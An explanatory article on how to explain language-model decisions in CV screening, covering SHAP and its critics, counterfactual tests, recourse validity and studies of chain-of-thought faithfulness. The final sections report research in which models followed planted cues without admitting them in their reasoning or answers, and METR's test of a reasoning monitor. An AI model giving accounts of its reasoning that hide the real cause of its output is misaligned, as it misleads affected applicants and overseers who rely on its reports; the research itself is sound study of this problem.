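A neutral value is harder to choose for a career gap. The builder could substitute continuous employment, which compares the applicant with somebody who had no gap. The builder could also remove all dates from the CV, which compares the applicant with somebody whose history is unknown, though a model might distrust a CV without dates. Either comparison could be useful, but an applicant who sees only "career gap: −0.38" cannot tell which one the builder made.

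SHAP software often replaces an input with values from other people's records, rather than with a neutral value, and averages the results. This compares the applicant with a mix of other applicants, so someone has to decide whose records to include.

### A test on financial decisions

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) calculated SHAP values for four open-weight language models on three financial tasks. The models estimated the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker in Hong Kong would fail to renew a licence. All the inputs came from tables, so the researchers did not have to decide how to divide free text.

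The method still needed many model calls. For each loan they explained, the researchers sampled four orderings of the 21 features and filled in hidden values from five typical records, which took about 440 calls. They explained 250 cases for each combination of model and task, and estimate the total at about 1.32 million calls.

They also asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on the outcome, and checked its answer against the SHAP values. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

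| Model | Average agreement, label only | Average agreement, label with a short explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models rated features by their names. A model might describe any feature with "profit" in its name as having a positive effect, regardless of how it uses the number. They suggest checking this by replacing the names with neutral labels.

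These results are weak evidence about the models that a recruitment product would use in late 2026. The four models have between 3 and 9 billion parameters and did poorly at the tasks, with averages from 0.53 to 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also asked about each feature in general, so the study does not test a model's explanation of a particular decision. Some of the disagreement could be due to the SHAP values, which were calculated from only four orders and five typical records. The researchers acknowledge that different choices might have changed these values.

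### Misleading even when exact

More calls would reduce the noise in a SHAP score, but some critics argue that even the exact score can be misleading. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, which in recruitment could be a professional licence and fluency in French.

| Licence | French | Output |
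| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

Consider an applicant who has the licence and speaks French, and whose output is 1. Anyone with the licence gets 1, whether or not they speak French, so this applicant's result could change only if the licence were missing. A natural answer is that the licence decided the result and French was irrelevant.

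SHAP gives the opposite answer. When a feature is hidden, SHAP averages over its possible values:

- with both hidden, the average output is 0.75
- with only the licence showing, it is 1
- with only French showing, it is 1.25
- with both showing, it is 1

Revealing the licence raises the output by 0.25 when it is revealed first and lowers the output by 0.25 when it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0. Revealing French adds 0.5 when it is revealed first and nothing when it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

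*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same researchers, proves that such failures also occur in arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers and in models whose output changes smoothly. The problem is therefore not limited to examples like this one, which may look contrived because having a licence lowers the output for French speakers. The researchers have not shown how common the problem is in the models that companies use.

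Part of the defence is that SHAP's critics mean something different by "important" from what SHAP measures. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that importance has no single correct definition, though they do not address the counterexample. A feature can be irrelevant because the model's formula ignores it, because it adds no information to the other features, or because changing it has no causal effect. A method that correctly identifies one kind of irrelevance may be wrong about another. On this view, SHAP correctly shows that French raises the average output when nobody knows whether the applicant has a licence, but it was never meant to identify which feature guaranteed the result.

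The critics had already considered that objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They replied that SHAP's supporters had promised more, including a score of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction, and that they could see no other meaning for the scores that would not mislead people. This reply is fair when the reader is a rejected applicant, who will take "French: 0.25, licence: 0" to mean that French mattered and the licence did not, whatever a statistician meant by the numbers.

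Chen and Guo use one neutral applicant instead of an average, but the scores would then depend on which neutral applicant is chosen. If the neutral applicant has neither qualification, the licence gets +0.5 and French gets +1. If the neutral applicant speaks French but has no licence, the licence gets −0.5 and French gets 0. Their proof does not apply to the licence because having one helps some applicants and hurts others.

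Létoffé and colleagues propose a different score. They set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise, then apply Shapley's formula as before. In the example, the licence gets 1 and French gets 0. Their software, nuSHAP, often ranks features very differently from SHAP. On a scale from 0 (no overlap between the top-ranked features) to 1 (a perfect match), their average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of flowers.

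Their score has problems too. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), from outside this group, accepts that SHAP has theoretical drawbacks, but points out that a score that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features cannot be computed quickly in general. nuSHAP avoids this by checking the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. The idea also works poorly for a language model whose answers vary. In the three-field example, the real CV leads to an interview in 20% of runs, so even showing all three fields does not guarantee a rejection.

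In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar (mindfulmodeler) agrees with many criticisms of explanation methods but objects to abandoning the methods, which Molnar calls "explainability perfectionism". This position is reasonable for a builder looking for faults in its own product, who loses an afternoon to a misleading score, but it is less comforting for an applicant, who gets one explanation and cannot run another test. The employer can at least report direct comparisons, such as the increase from 0.20 to 0.80 without the gap, which do not depend on Shapley's averaging.

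### Methods that need fewer calls

Some methods make fewer calls by testing fewer combinations. Naudot and colleagues tried a sliding window, calculating Shapley values for three neighbouring parts at a time and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The number of calls then grows roughly in line with the length of the prompt instead of doubling with each added part. But the scores no longer sum to the total effect, and two parts with identical effects can get different scores. The window can also miss a combination of distant parts, such as a gap on page one and its explanation on page three.

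Another approach is to train a second, smaller model to predict the attributions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this with Shapley values for text classifiers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses only the prompts and responses of a closed model. Its software learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences, then estimates how much each prompt sentence influenced a chosen response sentence. After training, neither method needs further calls to the original model. Both add another approximation, and the builder would have to retrain Rezaee and colleagues' software for each new model.

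*Rule of Thumb* also needs no extra calls, but it measures something different. LIME and SHAP ask how the output changes when somebody alters part of the input. Rule of Thumb asks how much knowing that part helps to predict the output. It fits one model to a whole collection of past inputs and outputs:

C(x) ≈ F( Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G )

C(x) is the original model's output for input x, and G is the best guess without any information about the input. Each fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much that guess should change once the value of feature j is known. F leaves the total unchanged for a score, or converts it into a probability for a yes-or-no decision. During training, the software repeatedly hides random features so that the formula can give a reasonable guess from any subset of the features.

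| Method | Model calls to explain one more decision |
| --- | --- |
| LIME, default setting | 5,000 |
| SHAP, default setting | 500 |
| SHAP as AlMarri and colleagues used it for loans | About 440 |
| Exact Shapley values, three fields, 30 runs each | 240 |
| Rezaee and colleagues, after training | 0 |
| Rule of Thumb | 0 |

Rule of Thumb tests its method on CV summaries that GPT-4.1 nano had screened for an IT job. The model accepted an IT administrator and rejected a biology teacher, and the method highlighted the words in each summary that best predicted the result. The method can also use information that was not in the input. For instance, an auditor could add applicants' ethnicity and see whether it helps predict the decisions.

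In a separate test on court judgments, the method's highlights scored 0.77 for matching the passages that people had marked as important, compared with 0.74 for SHAP's and 0.47 for random highlighting. This shows that the highlights were plausible but not that they were faithful, since the model may have relied on passages that no lawyer would consider important.

A feature can predict a decision without affecting it. Suppose applicants with career gaps also tend to list older software, and the model marks them down only for the software. Rule of Thumb could give the gap a negative score, but replacing the gap with continuous employment would show that it has no effect. The two approaches can even give opposite directions for an effect. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, being 30 years old lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb but raised it according to SHAP.

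Rule of Thumb can still provide some explanation after a model is no longer available. In the earlier example of the retired Claude model, the employer could fit Rule of Thumb to its 400 stored applications and scores, provided that the same model and instructions produced all the scores. The employer might find that applicants with career gaps generally scored lower. It could tell the applicant about that pattern, but it could not say that the applicant's career gap caused their score of 58.

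## Testing what would have changed the decision

While the model is still running, the employer can check whether the career gap kept this applicant from getting an interview by removing the gap from the CV and having the model score the CV again. The result is a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give such explanations a fixed form: the model gave this score because certain variables had certain values, and if those values had been different and everything else the same, the score would have been different. In their example, a lender refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with an income of £45,000.

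Counterfactual testing suits a customer with interface access because it needs only inputs and outputs. It also produces something close to the explanation that the Court of Justice thought might be sufficient in CK. But a counterfactual describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. If a lender's model gave higher scores to applicants born in early January, "you would have got the loan if you had been born on 1 January" could be a true counterfactual explanation even if birthdays had no bearing on repayment.

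### Running the test

Many changes to a CV would lead to an interview, including replacing it with somebody else's. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore look for the smallest change that works. For data in columns, their software searches for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises missing the target, and d penalises straying from the real input. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance they suggest

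d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k usually varies between people. Dividing by it puts income and exam marks on a common scale. Adding up the absolute differences tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, so people can follow them.

A builder using a closed language model cannot copy this search. The software relies on gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in the input and which an interface does not provide. A CV also has no columns from which to calculate d. The builder has to propose changes and try them:

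1. Write down one change before looking at any results, such as replacing the career gap with continuous employment.
2. Send the saved prompt, unedited, at least 30 times and record how often the score reaches 70.
3. Send the edited prompt the same number of times with the same settings.
4. Repeat step 3 with several other wordings of the same change.
5. Reword the CV in ways that alter about as much text but not the meaning, and run those versions too.
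6. Report the rates for all the versions, with their uncertainty.

Because the output is partly random, the builder also has to decide what counts as changing the decision. A reasonable rule is that an edit changes it if it raises the interview rate above 0.5.

In the three-field example, the real CV reached 70 in 6 of 30 runs. Without the gap, it reached 70 in 24 runs, a rate of 0.80, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 0.92, all above 0.5. With a neutral address, the rate was 0.40, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.59, which includes 0.5. The best estimate is that a different address would not have led to an interview, but 30 runs are too few to be sure.

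*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) uses this kind of test to measure how often language models comply with reworded requests, and calculates the number of runs in advance. By the same method, a builder needs about 270 runs to have a 95% chance of showing that a true rate of 0.40 is below 0.5, with a 5% risk of a false result. At the earlier price of 2.4 cents per request, those runs cost less than $7. For text outputs rather than scores, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the whole spread of answers before and after an edit. It calculates the size of the shift and how likely a shift at least that large would be if the edit had made no difference.

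The rates also show that the rejection was partly due to chance. The unedited CV would have earned an interview in about one run in five, so scoring it again could have changed the decision.

### What else the edit changed

Replacing a two-year gap with continuous employment also adds two years of work. If the interview rate rises, the cause may be the removal of the gap or the extra experience. The builder can try to separate the two by testing another version, in which the applicant started work two years later and never stopped. That version has the same amount of experience as the original and no gap, but it makes the applicant look younger.

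*LIBERTy* (2026), a collection of artificial CV statements for testing explanations, handles such connections by specifying which attributes influence which. Gender, for example, affects the hiring label only through attributes such as education and work experience, so changing a person's gender changes those too. An ordinary edit that swaps "he" for "she" leaves education and work experience unchanged. It shows how the model treats the same record under a different gender, but not how it would treat the record this person might have had with that gender.

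Changing a fact in the input also changes the wording, even if the edit is a single word, so the wording may be what changed the output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and kept the gender the same, it changed 14.1% of its answers. Someone who ran only the first test might have reported a gender bias.

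More runs do not separate the effect of an edit from the effect of rewording. When Yang and colleagues re-examined a published study of medical triage, 14 of 24 comparisons showed effects larger than the model's ordinary randomness, but they could not distinguish 12 of those 14 from the effect of a paraphrase. In two of the three triage tasks, paraphrases that altered more of the text also changed more answers, so a fair comparison needs a paraphrase that alters about as much text as the edit does. The method can still find real effects. For example, changing a biography from male to female made two open-weight models less likely to choose "professor" and more likely to choose "nurse".

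*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) also compares an edit with irrelevant rewordings. It concludes that a sensitive test needs many different rewordings and repeated runs of each.

Wording can change decisions in recruitment too. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) rewrote CVs without changing the candidates' competence. Even the models that judged candidates best reversed a large fraction of their decisions. The study covers only open-weight models and 17 clusters of occupations, so the size of the effect in commercial products is unknown.

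Suppose three harmless rewordings of the applicant's CV give interview rates of 0.17, 0.23 and 0.27. The rate of 0.80 without the gap is then clearly higher than any of the rewordings produced. If the rewordings gave 0.45, 0.70 and 0.75, the employer could no longer attribute the decision to the gap, and the applicant would learn that better phrasing might have been enough, which is useful to know but embarrassing for an employer to admit.

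The comparison can be too strict, because a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning and so have a real effect of its own, making the edit look less important by comparison. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against treating a failed test as proof that an attribute has no effect. Their most sensitive measures also require token probabilities, which many closed models do not return.

### From a true statement to advice

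If several changes would each have led to an interview, somebody has to choose which to mention, and choosing the smallest is not neutral. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two competing lenders, one whose data equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income and one whose data equate it with $10,000. The lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither knows which change would be easier for that person, since a pay rise that is simple for one borrower may be out of reach for another.

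In real life, changing one factor can also change others. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan, and so moves to a better-paid job. The move resets the borrower's length of employment, which the model also uses but nobody mentioned, and the lender refuses again. A good letter would therefore include the factors the borrower should keep the same as well as those to change.

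An applicant can't undo a career gap but can add a line explaining it, so the builder should test that version too. If adding "two years caring for a parent" raises the rate from 0.20 to 0.60, the employer can suggest explaining the gap. If it makes no difference, the employer should say that the gap counted against the applicant, without implying that the applicant can fix it.

Advice can also become outdated before the person has followed it. An internship may take six months, while Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and the next vacancy will have a different job description. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest that the decision-maker could agree by contract to give the person the result they wanted if they meet the stated terms within a set period. This would be less risky for an employer promising an interview than for a lender, which might have to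 make a loan that its current model would refuse.

### When one reason is not enough

Testing one change at a time can miss the real causes. Suppose either the gap or a missing licence would be enough for the model to reject the CV. Removing only the gap or adding only the licence would not raise the interview rate, because the other problem would remain. The builder might then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

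*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes necessary factors from sufficient ones. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information would preserve the output. In the licence example, both factors are sufficient and neither is necessary, so the builder would find them only by testing for sufficiency or by changing both at once. The career gap in the three-field example is both necessary and sufficient. Removing it raises the rate to 0.80, and keeping it while making the other two fields neutral gives a rate of 0.30, which is still below 0.5.

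Arunkumar studied the same difficulty in a setting where exact answers exist. Fixed written rules determine every decision, and the language model only explains it. Four of the study's seven rule systems control access to computer resources, and the other three cover eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid.

Arunkumar defines an explanation as having recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal without changing what the person is asking for. Telling a student to apply for a different kind of aid does not count. In the earlier public-housing case, the explanation is true but has no recourse validity, because it cites only the family's assets and the home would still disqualify them. An explanation that cited both the assets and the home would have had recourse validity.

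A refusal can have several reasons, each a set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself. An explanation works only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason, because any reason left out still justifies the refusal. A single correct reason therefore works as an explanation only if it shares a fact with every other reason. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that worked.

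Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. The 37% failure rate mentioned earlier is for the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason. For one small model, Gemma-3-12B, the rate was 79%.

The table shows the average share of explanations with recourse validity. The small models have 8 to 21 billion parameters.

| Independent reasons for the refusal | Small open-weight models | The same, told to name every rule | Four open-weight models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
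| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored between 0.92 and 0.99 overall on refusals chosen because they had several reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best. An agency using one of them would rarely give useless advice about a simple refusal, but about one in six explanations would still fail when four or more rules blocked approval.

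These scores overstate the models' performance, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it never says which change. Arunkumar therefore also had three small models tell people exactly what would need to change, then applied the proposed changes. The applicant got approval in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations had recourse validity. Asking the models what to change produced barely better explanations than asking why the request failed, while asking for every rule helped much more.

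Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal the failures. Other language models judged 84% to 89% of the explanations correct or nearly so, whether or not they offered a way to change the decision. When asked whether acting on the explanation would change the decision, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. A human reviewer at a benefits agency could ask the same question.

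The finding also matters for American lenders. Regulation B's commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, but someone with five independent grounds for refusal could correct all four on the notice and still not get the loan.

The applicant's score of 58 is not based on written rules, but the employer can still use Arunkumar's test of applying the proposed change. Before sending a letter that recommends a change, the employer can make only that change to the saved prompt and run the model again.

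### Finding out what went wrong

The applicant may want grounds for having the rejection withdrawn rather than advice. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals help much less with challenging a rejection than people suppose. Advice has to concern things a person can change, such as qualifications, whereas a complaint often concerns race, sex, age or other things they cannot change. A method that looks for the easiest change will therefore tend to pass over the facts that would show the decision was unlawful.

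In a small experiment, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. For the three white students, the answer was a different exam score, while for the two Black students it was a different exam score and being white. This is good evidence that the predictions for the two Black students depended on race. But the researchers warn that an explanation that leaves race out does not show that race was irrelevant.

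Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The extra year may count as the smaller change, but they think Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose could truthfully mention only the year of experience.

Testing each protected characteristic separately is not enough either. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white, and still reject her if she were a man, but interview her if she were a white man. The number of combinations to test roughly doubles with each characteristic, reaching 31 for five yes-or-no characteristics. At 30 runs each, that is 930 requests, or about $22 per applicant at the earlier price, which is modest for one complaint, though the rewordings would multiply it. Deciding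 how to express ethnicity or disability in a CV without changing anything else is harder.

Some people also need more than the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. Knowing that a better result would have got him an interview was not enough to make his case, because he also had to show that his condition lowered his result and had no bearing on the work. His job reports supported this, but another applicant with the same result and explanation might have no such reports.

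Counterfactuals are weakest at revealing plain mistakes. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. The figures may be out of date, or the bank may have used the wrong formula. Aisha can spot the error if the bank tells her what ratio would have been enough, because her true ratio is already below it, but not if the bank tells her only that a larger deposit would have been enough. Since such errors are largely random, no method of choosing counterfactuals will reliably pick the one that exposes them. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

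Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell presented the detection of wrong data as a strength of counterfactuals, because an explanation that names the influential items saves a person from checking what may be tens of thousands of stored ones. That is a fair point about a credit bureau or an online platform, but a CV is two pages long and the applicant knows what it should contain. If the employer sends the applicant the text that the model received, a missing second page will be obvious without any testing.

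### Letting the applicant ask

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let each affected person ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, instead of receiving one that the decision-maker selected. A job applicant might ask about the gap in their résumé, their name, and the line about caring for a parent. This makes it harder for an employer to disclose only the harmless answers, and it draws on things that only the applicant knows.

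People may not know what to ask, however. Behm might not have realised that his condition was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore want published summaries of how the model performs and which features matter most on average. They also want case workers who know the system and earlier complaints. They accept that these measures cost money and that the information can help people game the system, which more advantaged people are better able to do. They also accept a cap on questions, because enough answers could let somebody reconstruct the model or infer private data about others. A builder who uses a language model is more likely to worry that applicants would work out the model's instructions.

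The proposal needs one adjustment when the model's answers vary from run to run. If each question got a single run, an applicant whose real chance of an interview was 0.20 could ask ten questions about irrelevant details and have an 89% chance of seeing at least one "interview" (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Each question should therefore get a batch of runs, with rewordings for comparison. Ten batches of 30 runs would cost about $7, not counting the rewordings.

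Under Huang and Grote's standard, the results need to show only a serious possibility that the decision was wrong, enough to make the employer review the case. If changing only the name raised the interview rate from 0.20 to 0.60 while harmless rewordings left it near 0.20, the applicant would have met that standard, even though a court might require much more evidence before finding discrimination.

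## Asking the model for its own reasons

The screening product returned a few sentences of reasons with the score of 58, so the employer can get an explanation without running any tests. If those reasons are too brief, the builder can send the conversation back to the model and ask why it gave that score. The reasons a model gives for its own output are called a self-explanation. One more request costs a cent or two, and the reply will sound like something a recruiter might write, so it is tempting to paste it into the letter.

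### Before or after the score

If the product asks for the score first and the reasons second, the reasons cannot have influenced the score, because the model writes its tokens in order. The model generates the reasons from an input that already contains the CV, the score of 58 and a request for reasons. The builder can test them by changing the 58 to an 81 in the saved conversation and asking again. If the model justifies the 81 just as fluently, its original reasons were poor evidence of why it gave the 58.

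*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internals. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. People learn this method at school, and it must be very common in the training text.

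A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer, but it does not have to. The model still has access to the whole CV when it writes the score, and may rely on something the reasoning left out. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses 13 for that side in the next step without mentioning the change, and gets the right total. Following the written steps with 16 would have given a different answer.

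A chain of thought is called faithful if it identifies all the factors that causally affected the answer and correctly describes how they did so. It doesn't have to report every calculation. Many researchers don't check whether a chain of thought is faithful. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, 217 based their method or a safety claim on the assumption that the text reflects what the model computes.

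### Planting a cue

Nobody can look up the true reason for a closed model's answer, so researchers supply one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how many of the accompanying texts mention the cue.

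An early version of this test, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, used prompts containing worked examples whose correct answers all had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the method to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in about 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

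Those two models are old now. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of cue, for a total of 41,832 runs. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these in which the model's text acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure, but Young used blunter cues and possibly a later version of the model.

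Someone must also decide what counts as acknowledging a cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran several automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 texts. One searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. Another used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the cue had been a reason for the answer.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
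| --- | --- | --- |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The answer the model supposedly gave before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The phrase search alone gave 74.4% overall. The classifiers also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other. A text can mention the professor, appear to work the problem out independently, and still arrive at the professor's answer. The first classifier would count that text as faithful, and the second might not. An applicant needs the stricter standard, because a letter that mentions the career gap in passing but gives something else as the reason is still misleading.

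These rates are probably all too optimistic for recruitment. The cues are mostly whole sentences that point to an answer, whereas a name or a gap between two dates is easy to pass over. In Karvonen and Marks's CV experiment, for example, the reasoning never mentioned the signals of race or gender that had flipped decisions.

The reasoning and the answer can also differ in whether they refer to the cue. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had given the cued answer, and searched both texts for words connected with the cue. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers.

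That gap may overstate the problem. The word list includes "evaluation" and "source", which a long reasoning text might contain by chance. The prompt also asked the models only to select an option, so some answers may have been too short to mention anything. A screening product that asks for reasons might do better. But an applicant would normally receive the answer text, which was less informative than the reasoning text.

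### Whether the reasoning does any work

Another way to test a chain of thought is to damage it and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, had answered correctly in several steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

The error led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on school maths problems, compared with 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error could explain part of the difference, since the maths problems got changed numbers and the other questions got false statements. But when Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, wrong answers rose to 64.5%. The written steps therefore seem to matter more when a question is harder for the model.

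CV screening is hard to place on this scale because a score out of 100 has no correct value against which to measure difficulty. An applicant with none of the required qualifications is presumably an easy case, so the written reasons may affect the score least in the most clear-cut rejections.

Larger models are not necessarily better in this respect. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models using only interface access. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

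| Model | Removing a sentence changed the answer: film reviews | Removing a sentence changed the answer: school maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

The figures show that the particular sentences on the page often made no difference to the answer. A low figure does not prove that the reasoning is false, though. If two sentences give the same reason, removing either one changes nothing, and the model can also work the answer out again from the question.

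The effect also depended on the task. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, removing a sentence of Claude's reasoning changed its answer 35% of the time, compared with 3% for reviews with a single signal. This is mildly encouraging for CV screening, since most CVs have conflicting signals. Asking for better reasoning made little difference. When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, and the share of steps that mattered rose from 14.1% to 15.4%.

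If a model's stated reasons explain its decision, they should change when the decision changes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models 200 factual questions and showed them documents containing a wrong answer. Under different instructions, the same model sometimes accepted the document and sometimes rejected it. Jeripity Venkata found 71 such pairs of responses, removed phrases such as "the document says", and compared the reasoning in each pair. The average similarity was 0.784 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.817 when the model had given the same answer twice. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about a Japanese astronomer in both responses, but accepted the claim that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the other.

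Similarity scores of this kind are higher when texts share a subject, so two texts about one astronomer will score fairly high even if they reach different conclusions. GPT-4o was also an exception, because its reasoning did change with its answer. Still, the builder can easily run the same comparison on the screening product. In the three-field example, the unedited CV reached 70 in 6 of 30 runs. If the reasons given in those six runs are similar to the reasons given in the other 24, they do not explain why the applicant missed an interview.

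A recruiter's agreement with the score does not confirm the model's stated reasons. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning depended on earlier text that the step's stated logic did not use. Across maths and multi-step questions, this hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

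### The case for reading it anyway

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that planted-cue tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, so any account of them in a few sentences has to leave things out. They took texts that had failed the cue test, from three small models, and replaced each text with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the texts had affected answers even though they omitted the cue.

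They also generated each explanation many times. If c out of n texts mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k texts drawn from them does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. Suppose 3 of 30 explanations of the applicant's score mention the career gap. A single explanation then has a 10% chance of mentioning it, but a batch of 16 has a 91% chance. In the study, Gemma 3 4B came close to 90% within 16 attempts when the cue was a professor's opinion. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for cues in metadata or formatting, extra attempts hardly helped.

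Researchers can fairly distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, but the distinction does little to help the applicant. A letter that lists four minor factors and omits the decisive one does not give the "principal" reasons that Regulation B requires of a lender, or explain the procedure "actually applied" under the GDPR. If one explanation in ten mentions the gap, the employer needs some other way to know that it is the one to send.

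METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a different argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decode, such as an email containing a brainteaser and an instruction to add 4 to its solution. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue. A separate model that read the reasoning, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions.

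This is strong evidence that a model cannot easily hide a complicated plan that it needs to write down. But a model can mark down a CV because of a name or a career gap without a complicated plan. The cues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were all simple enough to use without any written reasoning, and models often failed to mention them. The detector still caught nearly all of these cases, probably because a model that copies the answer to a hard maths problem has no real solution to show. Scoring a CV doesn't call for a worked solution, so a detector could not look for a missing one.

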